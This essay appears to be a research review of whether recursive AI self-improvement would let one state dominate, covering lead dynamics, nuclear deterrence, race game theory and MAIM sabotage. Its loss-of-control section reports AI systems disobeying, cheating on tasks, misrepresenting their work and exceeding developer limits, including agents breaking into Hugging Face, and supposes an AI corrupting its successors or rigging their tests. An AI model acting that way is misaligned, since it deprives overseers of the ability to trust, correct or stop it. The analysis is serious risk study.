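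Progress in hacking is easier to confirm, because an exploit either works or doesn't. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the widely used Linux operating system that would let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control of it. The AI also drafted repairs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face without permission, so these skills also work on real networks.

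The evidence from biology is much weaker. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised laboratory trial of AI models from mid-2025 and found no significant benefit to novices. That doesn't prove the models were useless. Developers have since released much stronger ones, but no comparable trial of them seems to exist. Amodei's forecast also involves AI that directs laboratory staff and robots, whereas the trial tested AI that advises beginners.

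Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that suggest new uses for existing drugs. This is a promising use of extra intelligence because these drugs have already been through some of the slow safety testing.

Software should be the easiest product for AI to deliver, since making another copy costs almost nothing. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Their estimates for developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, shrink as the work gets closer to a finished product:

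| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So an increase of 180% in commits led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both have equal weight and human effort stays fixed, even unlimited AI output raises the result of that stage by a factor of at most

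(½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

or 26%. AI could raise this limit by taking over the human work as well, and a superintelligence presumably would.

However, demand for the software is a separate limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. And a state that wants a cyberweapon doesn't need customers, so weak demand for apps does little to protect its rivals.

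### Digital fields first

Superintelligence could start work on every technology at once, but the results would probably arrive in sequence. Mathematics, software and hacking would come first, followed by new software for existing machines, such as drones and radars. Products that need new factories or long human trials would come much later. Timing could also vary within a field, since a new use for an old drug might reach patients years before a new drug.

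Technologies could advance in this order and still make a century of progress in a decade. Whether the slower fields lag by two years or twenty depends mainly on how well simulations can replace experiments and how soon robots can build factories without much human help. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and meeting regulations all take time. That seems too pessimistic for software, where AI already speeds up much of the work, but quite plausible for a missile shield. A state with superintelligence might therefore be able to attack a rival's computers years before it could stop the rival's missiles.

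## Whether a lead would turn into lasting dominance

The fourth premise in the case for recursion is that the leader can turn its gain into dominance before rivals catch up. That depends partly on how far behind they are, and a four-month delay can matter much more in some cases than in others.

### How four months becomes a twentyfold gap

If AI capabilities grow at a steady exponential rate, a laboratory that stays four months behind the leader also stays behind by the same ratio. But if the growth rate itself rises, the same four-month lag becomes a larger relative gap, because the leader improves by a larger factor in each successive four months.

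In the illustration of an explosion by Chan and colleagues, the leader's software doubles in quality after 4.5 months, then after another 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months. Suppose a follower takes the same path four months later. When the leader's recursion begins, the follower's software is

2^(−4/4.5) ≈ 0.54

times as good as the leader's, or slightly more than half. The gap then grows as follows:

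| Months since the leader began | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Leader's software compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 1.9 times as good |
| 10.5 | 3 | 1.6 | 2.7 times |
| 14.0 | 5 | 2.8 | 4.6 times |
| 16.0 | 7 | 3.8 | 9.5 times |
| 17.2 | 9 | 4.5 | 23 times |

If better software reduces the computing power each automated researcher needs, the leader can by then run 23 of them for every one that the follower runs on the same number of chips. Ord warns that, for this reason, self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

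However, the follower will have the same software four months later. The leader benefits from the gap only if it keeps accelerating or does something decisive before then. The example also assumes that both sides have equal compute, that the follower copies nothing, and that software quality has no limit within reach, and none of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true.

### Theft, leaks and a ceiling

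Theft would shrink the gap the most. Suppose spies copy the leader's model in month 14 and the follower has it running a month later. If both have equal chips, the stolen AI can continue the research for the follower, who is then one month behind instead of four. At the end of the example, the leader's software is 3.3 times as good as the follower's instead of 23 times. Hendrycks and colleagues class insider threats as a "wicked" problem, meaning an open-ended one with no purely technical fix, whereas developers can patch a known flaw in their computer systems.

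Leaked training methods help a follower more slowly than a stolen model does, because the follower still has to train a model with them, which can take months. A leak in the last month of the example would therefore do little to help the follower before the leader finished.

Researchers who change employers also take methods with them, but fewer methods would probably spread this way during a recursion. If AI systems have designed the last three generations, a departing employee may know that a method worked without knowing how to reproduce it.

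A follower can also put many questions to the leader's model and train its own model on the answers. This practice, called distillation, requires access to the leader's model. The leader could block it by keeping its best systems for internal use, but would then give up the revenue that pays for more chips.

These routes and the followers' own research currently keep the gap small. Edwards and Emberson (May 2026), whom Chan and colleagues cite, found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag the best closed models by four months. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, so this lag is also a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China. The figure probably understates the leaders' advantage, because outsiders cannot include their unreleased models in the comparison.

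In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. A four-month lag in mid-2026 is little evidence of such a lead. But recursion had not started by then, and the twentyfold gap in the example above also starts from a four-month lag.

The assumption of equal compute overstates China's position relative to the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that about 75% of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15% was in China. The dataset is incomplete and dates from early 2025, so the ratio may have changed. If an American leader had five times as many chips and software 23 times as good, it could run 115 times as many AI researchers as a Chinese rival.

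More chips could also help a follower catch up. If its AI systems could already do all the research, a follower with twice the leader's chips would start with about 8% more AI researchers than the leader, since 2 × 0.54 = 1.08. In the growth model, the follower would also improve faster because it would have more easy improvements left to find, so it would overtake the leader. A government might be able to overtake a single leading company abroad this way by pooling the chips of several companies.

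A ceiling on software quality would let the follower catch up without any help. Suppose no further improvement is possible after the ninth doubling. The leader reaches that ceiling at 17 months, and the follower reaches it four months later. The leader's software is more than ten times as good as the follower's for less than three months in total.

A leader that wanted lasting dominance would have to use those months to stop the follower from catching up. According to Amadori and colleagues, those who expect dominance think the leader would shut down all other AI programmes, by threat or by force, and so make its position permanent. A lasting lead may therefore depend less on the shape of the growth curve than on whether the leader can coerce a rival within a few months.

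### Laboratories that learn from one another

Secrecy protects a lead, but it may also slow the leader down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* explores this by applying its reproduction numbers to three networks of laboratories:

| Network | Research effort | Delay before an improvement feeds back | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
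| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 years | 9.0 | 4.4 |

Among the closed laboratories, the leader starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1, the other two are below 1, and the three learn little from one another. Their abilities gradually diverge. In the open ecosystem, each laboratory is below 1 on its own, but they learn so much from one another that the network as a whole is above 1. The network gets from human-level AI to superintelligence in less than half the time the closed laboratories take, with a fifth less effort.

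In the global competition, rival blocs work harder but learn from each other slowly and unequally. They reach human-level AI before the open ecosystem does, but take longer to get from there to superintelligence.

Burtsev, who built the model, chose all these settings to illustrate different mechanisms and did not fit them to any company or country, so the numbers of years are not forecasts. The networks differ in effort and delay as well as openness, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to sharing.

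A state that seals off its laboratories would plausibly protect its own discoveries but lose access to some made elsewhere. It would lose less if its own AI systems produced nearly all the ideas it used, or if it could keep reading its rivals' work without publishing its own.

### What a better AI would have to be turned into

A leader could gain a temporary edge, subnuclear dominance or a strategic monopoly, and the evidence for these outcomes differs greatly.

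A temporary lead is the most plausible kind, because leading developers already have one. It could matter most in hacking, where a few months is enough time to find and exploit flaws. Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They also point out that if AI strengthens defence more than attack in some fields, a gap in ability could make the world more stable.

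Subnuclear dominance, the power to defeat rivals in any conflict short of nuclear war, requires military forces as well as software. The United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its operations against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*. In both cases, the United States used these capabilities alongside its existing military power, against a much weaker opponent without nuclear weapons.

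Superior technology has also failed to make opponents obey. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this in an interview with 80,000 Hours about *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, their 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Winter-Levy gave the examples of Vietnam and the Taliban, which both outlasted a technologically dominant United States.

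Nuclear weapons limit coercion further. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, but they can't make it give way on issues it cares about. Winter-Levy explains that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on who has more resources than on who is willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war. An AI-driven economic boom would give the leading country more resources, but would not necessarily make it more willing to take that risk.

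A strategic monopoly would require the leader to escape that risk altogether.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a state would have to gain before a first strike was worth the gamble. If π is the probability that the strike destroys the rival's whole arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the up-front cost, the gain must be at least

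V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Suppose I is 1 and D is 1,000. The gain must be at least 112 if the chance of success is 90%, but a gain of 11 is enough if the chance is 99%. AI that made an attacker slightly more confident could therefore make a first strike look far more attractive.

For a race to human-level AI, the same model instead assumes that the winner dominates in every domain, leaving the loser without a second strike. But a loser with missile submarines at sea would still have one, unless the winner's AI could find them. Goldstein and Salib (2025) therefore argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that winning the race will not let a country rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives.

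Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence would probably survive, at least if AI develops gradually. They see three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying every weapon first, cutting the links between leaders and their forces, or shooting down the missiles.

AI might find submarines by combining faint clues from sonar, disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that detects wakes on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes large fleets of radar satellites, as well as satellites that use pulses of light to detect submarines as deep as 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines, since the satellites would see them only some of the time.

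Submarines are very hard to find in the ocean. A searcher has to cover tens of millions of square miles of noisy water that blocks radar almost completely, and detection with light pulses requires clear weather. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. During the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well for a time, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

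An attacker would need to. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines, and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If these chances are independent, the chance of getting all ten is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

or 60%. A single survivor might carry as many as 200 warheads. To be 95% sure of sinking all ten, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.5% for each.

**Mobile launchers.** Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels and under bridges and netting. Finding these trucks looks like a better problem for AI, because the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Governments parade the trucks in public, so there are plenty of pictures to train on. Even if AI only narrowed the search area, the attacker would need fewer warheads to destroy any launchers in it.

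But the defender's countermeasures are cheap. It can cover more roads with netting, build decoy trucks, or drive the real ones faster. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites. A country with much weaker AI could do most of this, and each measure would leave the attacker less sure that it had found everything.

**Command networks.** An AI-assisted cyberattack might delay an order to retaliate, which could give the attacker time to hunt for the remaining weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons could strike command posts very quickly. Cyberattack is the hardest of these threats for outsiders to judge, because governments keep the networks and their flaws secret. An attacker would also find it hard to judge, because testing its malware on the real network would look like starting a war.

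Even if a state used its lead in AI to carry out a successful first strike, its rival might still retaliate. Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

Missile defence would require interceptors to hit missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound within half an hour of launch. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into the country.

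### Cost, time and nerve

Pimpale replies that cost has protected nuclear arsenals more than physics has. He argues that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, because much of that cost pays for the thinking engineers do to design, document and test components. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

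His own figures show how hard a tenfold cut would be. At two launch companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that for free and nothing else changed, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper components and cheaper manufacturing, which includes a lot of physical work.

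Pimpale imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million, which gives the attacker the advantage. He then shows how the advantage would shift to the defender if the interceptor cost only $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold cut. The tenfold cut he forecasts would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the attacker could still add decoys for much less.

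The bigger problem for a leader is that fleets of satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors would take years to build, even with excellent designs. A follower four months behind would soon have excellent designs too, and it could see the satellites going up. Pimpale's argument therefore holds only if the lead lasts for years or the leader stops its rival early.

Defenders can also be slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI suddenly made submarines detectable, no country could redesign them within 17 months, though it could buy netting for its trucks in that time.

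The greatest danger is a breakthrough that doesn't require building anything. A leader might use AI to get much more out of satellite and sonar data it already collects, and rivals might not notice. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could create this kind of temporary advantage, and think governments should take the possibility seriously even if it is unlikely.

The leading country would still have to trust its AI system's answer. If advisers told a US president that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon, destroying those weapons would mean launching hundreds of warheads based on a claim nobody could test. American leaders did not launch a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union during the US nuclear monopoly, even though the Soviets could not retaliate in kind. Pimpale suggests that future leaders may be less reluctant, because very accurate missiles could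 destroy silos with small warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

Strategists also disagree about how complete a first strike has to be. The most common view among academics is that destroying 90% of an arsenal is pointless, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. The US government has long favored damage limitation instead, the view that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. A government that thinks this way might gain leverage from AI long before it could disarm a rival completely.

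Whether a lead turns into lasting dominance depends as much on what rivals believe as on what the leader can do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that AI that reliably located missile submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. A frightened rival might then make concessions, but it might also put its missiles on higher alert.

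On present evidence, a strategic monopoly is the least likely of the three outcomes. The leader would have to be nearly certain of defeating submarines, launchers and command networks simultaneously, within a period that may last only months. A monopoly is most plausible if progress is extremely fast, because the leader might then find a new method before its rivals could adapt.

### Whether the state or the company would hold the prize

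Governments compete for the prize, but private companies are building the systems. At first, a government would have more power than a company, because it controls the courts, the police and the army, and can seize a data centre or cut off its electricity. The company would have the model, the staff who understand it, and probably several months' experience of using it before its release.

That last advantage could be important in an explosion. In the example at the start, the leader's software goes from less than five times to 23 times as good as its rival's in about three months. A government that relied on public releases might learn of the change only after it had happened.

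Full autonomy would also make a lead easier to seize or steal. Today, a government that seized an AI company might lose the researchers it needed. If AI systems did all the research, the government would need mainly the model and the chips. A foreign thief would benefit for the same reason.

Chan and colleagues worry that people with privileged or secret access to the best systems could use them against existing institutions. A company could, for example, aim highly effective persuasion at the officials who regulate it. Governments could also abuse their position by slowing research at every company except a favoured one.

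Even if a state won the race, a small group within its government, or within the company, might end up with the prize. A leader who wants to seize power currently needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do enough of their work to make this cooperation less necessary. Amadori and colleagues also doubt that the winning state could be sure of remaining internally stable.

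Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems in government to follow the law, and giving courts, legislatures and citizens AI tools of their own. They want this work to begin early because legal and physical safeguards can take years to put in place, while in their example the whole acceleration takes 17 months.

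## Losing control, and how rivals would respond

The last premise in the case for recursion is that the leader keeps control. A country with the most capable AI systems gains very little if it can no longer direct, correct or stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion could give one state a strategic monopoly, but they also think loss of control is the default result of a recursion run at full speed.

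### Why a full-speed recursion would be hard to control

Control is difficult from the first generation of AI systems that do research, because developers can't yet train a model to follow instructions reliably. Chan and colleagues report that today's systems sometimes disobey, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work. Recent generations have also become harder to oversee. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents at leading companies acted outside the limits their developers had set, in some cases against other organisations.

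A recursion would put systems like these in charge of designing their successors, so a fault in one could spread to later ones. Ord points out that a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it. A spy might do something similar. AI research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who compromised one could subtly influence future systems.

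Small risks also build up over many generations. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of producing a successor that people can control. The chance that nothing goes wrong in 20 generations is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

or 82%. This assumes that the risks are independent and that nobody repairs an earlier fault. A well-behaved generation might well find and repair one, but a badly behaved generation would be helping to choose the tests for its own successor.

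Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. Good behaviour in a weak model is little evidence of how a strong one will behave, since the strong one may be able to do harm that the weak one couldn't. It is also unclear what a rehearsal should cover. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, that tried to list the conditions under which starting a recursion would make sense. The suggestions ranged from repairing weaknesses in computer networks to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

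Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, thinks the list was so varied because the participants imagined different outcomes. Some had in mind a much stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly inside computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow. In the most extreme case, people would see the world changing but could not understand what the AI was doing or why. They would be in the position of a dog, which can't help its owner choose between moving to Japan and moving to Turkey. Conitzer doubts that anyone knows which outcome to expect.

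Faster progress could also make faults harder to fix. If overseers need six months to notice a fault, find its cause and test a repair, then at the tenfold pace that Hendrycks and colleagues suppose, AI would make five years of progress at today's pace in that time, and the repair might no longer fit the systems in use.

People could insist on approving each step, but Conitzer doubts that their approval would mean much. Judges deciding bail already tend to defer to fairly simple software that labels a defendant high-risk. To reject a step, staff at an AI laboratory would have to overrule a superhuman system's arguments about an even more capable successor.

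These arguments don't make loss of control certain, and most of them are weaker for a slower recursion in which people examine every generation. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss ways to control a recursion, though thezvi doubts that their proposals would be enough. A slower recursion would also give rivals more time to catch up, so a government that chose it for safety would give up part of its lead.

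### Whether AI could do the safety research as well

Faster AI research could also speed up work on keeping AI under control. Chan and colleagues give this as one reason the worst outcomes might not happen, and they cite a case in which AI systems working on their own produced better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had.

But safety research may speed up less than other AI research, because its results are harder to check. A laboratory can measure fairly quickly whether a new method trains a small model more efficiently, but it has no comparable way to measure whether a future system will stay honest once it is more capable than the people questioning it. AI systems could do some of the questioning, but Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rely on them for oversight.

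Conitzer has a more basic objection to handing over all the work of alignment (giving AI the goals its developers intend) to AI. The AI that took over alignment research would be the last system people aligned themselves, and if they got its goals wrong, its later research would rest on the same mistake. He thinks automated alignment research would be better than nothing if someone started a recursion anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". He gets the impression that even the approach's keenest supporters do not feel ready for a recursion.

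The objection is much weaker if AI does most of the safety research but people decide when to proceed. Those people would need enough time to understand the results, and a government in a race might not allow it.

### Compton's threshold and "Better dead than Red"

During the Manhattan Project, physicists considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations indicated that it would not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million.

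Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed the view that defeat by a communist power would be worse than nuclear war. An official who felt the same way about a rival's superintelligence might start a recursion despite thinking it very dangerous.

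Suppose, for example, that each government assigns a value of 100 to dominating the world, 85 to a world in which both powers hold back, 10 to being dominated, and 0 to a loss of control, which is equally bad for everyone. If only one country starts a recursion, the chance of losing control is 20%. If both start, it is 30%, and each has an equal chance of winning if control holds. Starting alone is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, and holding back while the rival starts is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If both start, each gets 0.7 × 55 = 38.5 on average.

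| | Rival holds back | Rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 85 | 8 |
| **Government starts** | 80 | 38.5 |

A government that trusts its rival to hold back should also hold back, since 85 is more than 80. If it expects the rival to start, it should start too, since 38.5 is much more than 8. Both governments can therefore end up with 38.5 instead of 85, even if neither is reckless or misinformed.

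The fear of being dominated can outweigh even a very high risk of losing control. In this example, a government that expected its rival to start would join in even if doing so raised the chance of losing control from 20% to 85%. If it took "Better dead than Red" literally and valued domination below 0, it would join in even if that made loss of control certain. Reassurance from the rival would have to be very convincing, because the government would prefer to hold back only if its value for life under the rival's dominance rose from 10 to about 78.

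Optimism about safety also makes restraint harder. If the government thought the risk from a single recursion was 10% instead of 20%, starting alone would be worth 90, and it would start regardless of what it expected its rival to do.

### Conitzer's flammable house

Conitzer's simpler analysis helps show which assumptions matter. Each player gains 1 from starting its own recursion and nothing from the other's, while each recursion causes each player an expected harm of r. If the harms add up, both players get 1 − 2r when both start. When only one starts, that player gets 1 − r and the other gets −r.

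He compares this with the opposite extreme, in which a second recursion adds no danger at all, perhaps because recursion either always ends in disaster or never does. Both players then get 1 − r if both start. His formulas give these results:

| Harm from a recursion (r) | If the harms add up | If a second recursion adds no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
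| 3/4 | Both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| 3/2 | Both hold back | Each holds back only if it expects the other to |

With r at 3/4 and harms that add up, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither started. RAND describes the race between the United States and China in similar terms, with each side afraid that slowing down could give the other a decisive advantage.

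The bottom right of the table is a different game, the Stag Hunt, in which restraint is stable as long as both sides expect it. Conitzer illustrates it with two tenants who share a house that may contain extremely flammable materials. Both like candles, but neither would risk lighting one if they lived there alone. If one tenant is going to light candles anyway, though, the other gains nothing by holding back.

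He finds it odd that two people would end up in the burning house when the obvious default is to light nothing. His best explanation is habit. The tenants had always lit small candles, which did no damage, so when the shop had only large ones, they lit those. AI companies are similarly used to pressing ahead with each new model, and everyone expects them to do the same with recursion.

The example with values of 85 and 38.5 has the same structure as the flammable house, but Conitzer assumes that a rival's success does a player no harm. He says that another number would not affect his argument. The number doesn't change what each player should do, but it does change whether they regret doing it. If one country's gain of 1 were another's loss of 1, as in a contest for dominance, both would be worse off for starting at any positive r, and the harmless-looking top row of the table would become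 a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The race is worse for both sides the more a government values recursion as a means of dominance, and the less it values recursion for medicines and economic growth. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, reaches a related conclusion. It finds that a race to superintelligence would threaten international stability more than the nuclear arms race did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*.

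Conitzer thinks rival governments should be able to agree not to start an intelligence recursion, but a government may not know whether its rival has started one.

### Sabotage as a way to stop the race

Governments can also stop the rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. In their ladder of responses, a government first spies on the project, then interferes with it covertly, then attacks it openly through computer networks, and then strikes the data centres. As a last resort, it threatens things unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down.

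They think a crude form of this regime already exists. If a rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may dominate everyone else. Other states have reason to intervene either way, and they have the means. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

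If such sabotage worked, a government that got close to the prize would lose its project before it could use it. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect this to last forever, but they hope it would hold for some years, until governments could check on one another well enough for a more stable arrangement. In the meantime, they recommend agreeing on the steps of the ladder in advance and allowing inspections.

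In the example above, sabotage would change what happens to a government that holds back. Suppose it has a chance q of stopping the rival and restoring the outcome worth 85. Ignoring other costs, it does better to attack the project than to join the race if

85 × q + 8 × (1 − q) > 38.5

which is true when q is above about 40%. If an attack also has a 20% chance of causing a war as bad as losing control, q has to be above about 52%. The case for MAIM therefore depends on how well sabotage works and how often it leads to war, and its critics are doubtful about both.

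*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some support to the claim that sabotage is the default. In the simplest version of its model, the United States and China each choose once, and both choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. States that face each other year after year may do better.

thezvi is less sure that governments would act at all. Each would have to believe that superintelligence was near, that its rival believed it too, and that the rival would really attack. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A threat could also be sincere and still fail because the other side did not believe it.

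### Whether rivals would notice, and where the line is

A government can't respond to a recursion it hasn't noticed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Much of the evidence would be inside private companies.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects. They add that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections.

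The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of superintelligence, finds this circular. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a government would demand inspections under threat of attack once its rival crossed a line, but would need the inspections to know that the rival had crossed it. Espionage partly solves this problem, because a government with good grounds for suspicion can ask for proof that it is wrong. But a government acting on suspicion alone might also attack a harmless project.

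Even with full access, an inspector would need to know what to look for. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at a recursion itself, which they say would clearly justify sabotage. MIRI replies that a laboratory can approach that point through many small changes, none of which seems worth a war. Anthropic's recent acceleration fits this worry, because its pace roughly doubled while people still ran the research. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is a clear line.

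Vague red lines can deter rivals, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. The comparison with AI is only partly convincing, because a country would know if its power grid failed but might not know if a rival had taken the last human researchers off an AI project.

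A rival may also have little time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months or years, long enough to intervene. Yet in Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, most of the acceleration comes near the end, so a rival that waited for unmistakable signs would have only a few months to confirm them, choose a response and carry it out.

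MIRI would move the line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Governments could monitor both more easily than they could monitor research. But everyone would also have to wait for the benefits of advanced AI.

### Whether sabotage would stop a recursion or only delay it

A company could start a recursion by moving chips it already owns from serving customers to doing research. It would not need a new data centre, and the existing one would look the same from the outside. The project might later need far fewer chips. In the same 17-month example, software becomes 512 times as efficient, so a task that took 100,000 chips at the start would take about 200 at the end. The owner would still want all its chips, because more chips would mean faster progress. Losing a large data centre would therefore slow the project but might not end it.

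An attacker would also have many targets to hit. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues Rehman and Mueller had already criticised the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025).

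Covert sabotage has limits. MIRI notes that developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly. MIRI admits the sample is small.

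A delay can still be useful. Losing four months wipes out a four-month lead, provided the rival loses no time. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore say that MAIM does not need to prevent superintelligence to be worthwhile. Sabotage could steer its target towards safer methods, make it spend money on protection, and reveal whether it is determined to continue regardless.

Rehman and colleagues raised a sharper objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. The optimistic government from the earlier example values starting alone at 90 and mutual restraint at 85. If sabotage had a 50% chance of stopping it and simply returned it to 85, trying would be worth 87.5, still better than holding back. To deter this government, a failed attempt would have to bring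 a loss of more than 5 points on top of the loss of the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would cost more, because the government would have to spend heavily to protect its project, and that it would also bring further escalation. They may well be right, but then deterrence comes from the higher steps of the escalation ladder, where MIRI thinks the danger of uncontrolled escalation is greatest.

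### Whether threats would cause the war they are meant to prevent

Mazarr fears that two countries watching each other for signs of a breakthrough would misread what they saw. He and his colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first official policy.

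Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by pre-emption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. Without an agreed escalation ladder, frightened states would strike earlier and on worse information, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might see war as its only chance.

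This reply works only if states would be frightened enough to strike anyway. Mazarr doubts they would be, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with no single moment that threatens a rival with defeat. He also reports that Chinese experts, for now, mostly see the competition as gradual. If he is right, governments that adopted MAIM would be threatening war over a moment that never comes. But his gradual strategy could leave a country unprepared if recursion can produce a sudden lead.

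He instead proposes a mutual promise not to attack AI projects, better intelligence gathering, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and, above all, resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prepare to withstand whatever happens, without trying to win the race or slow it.

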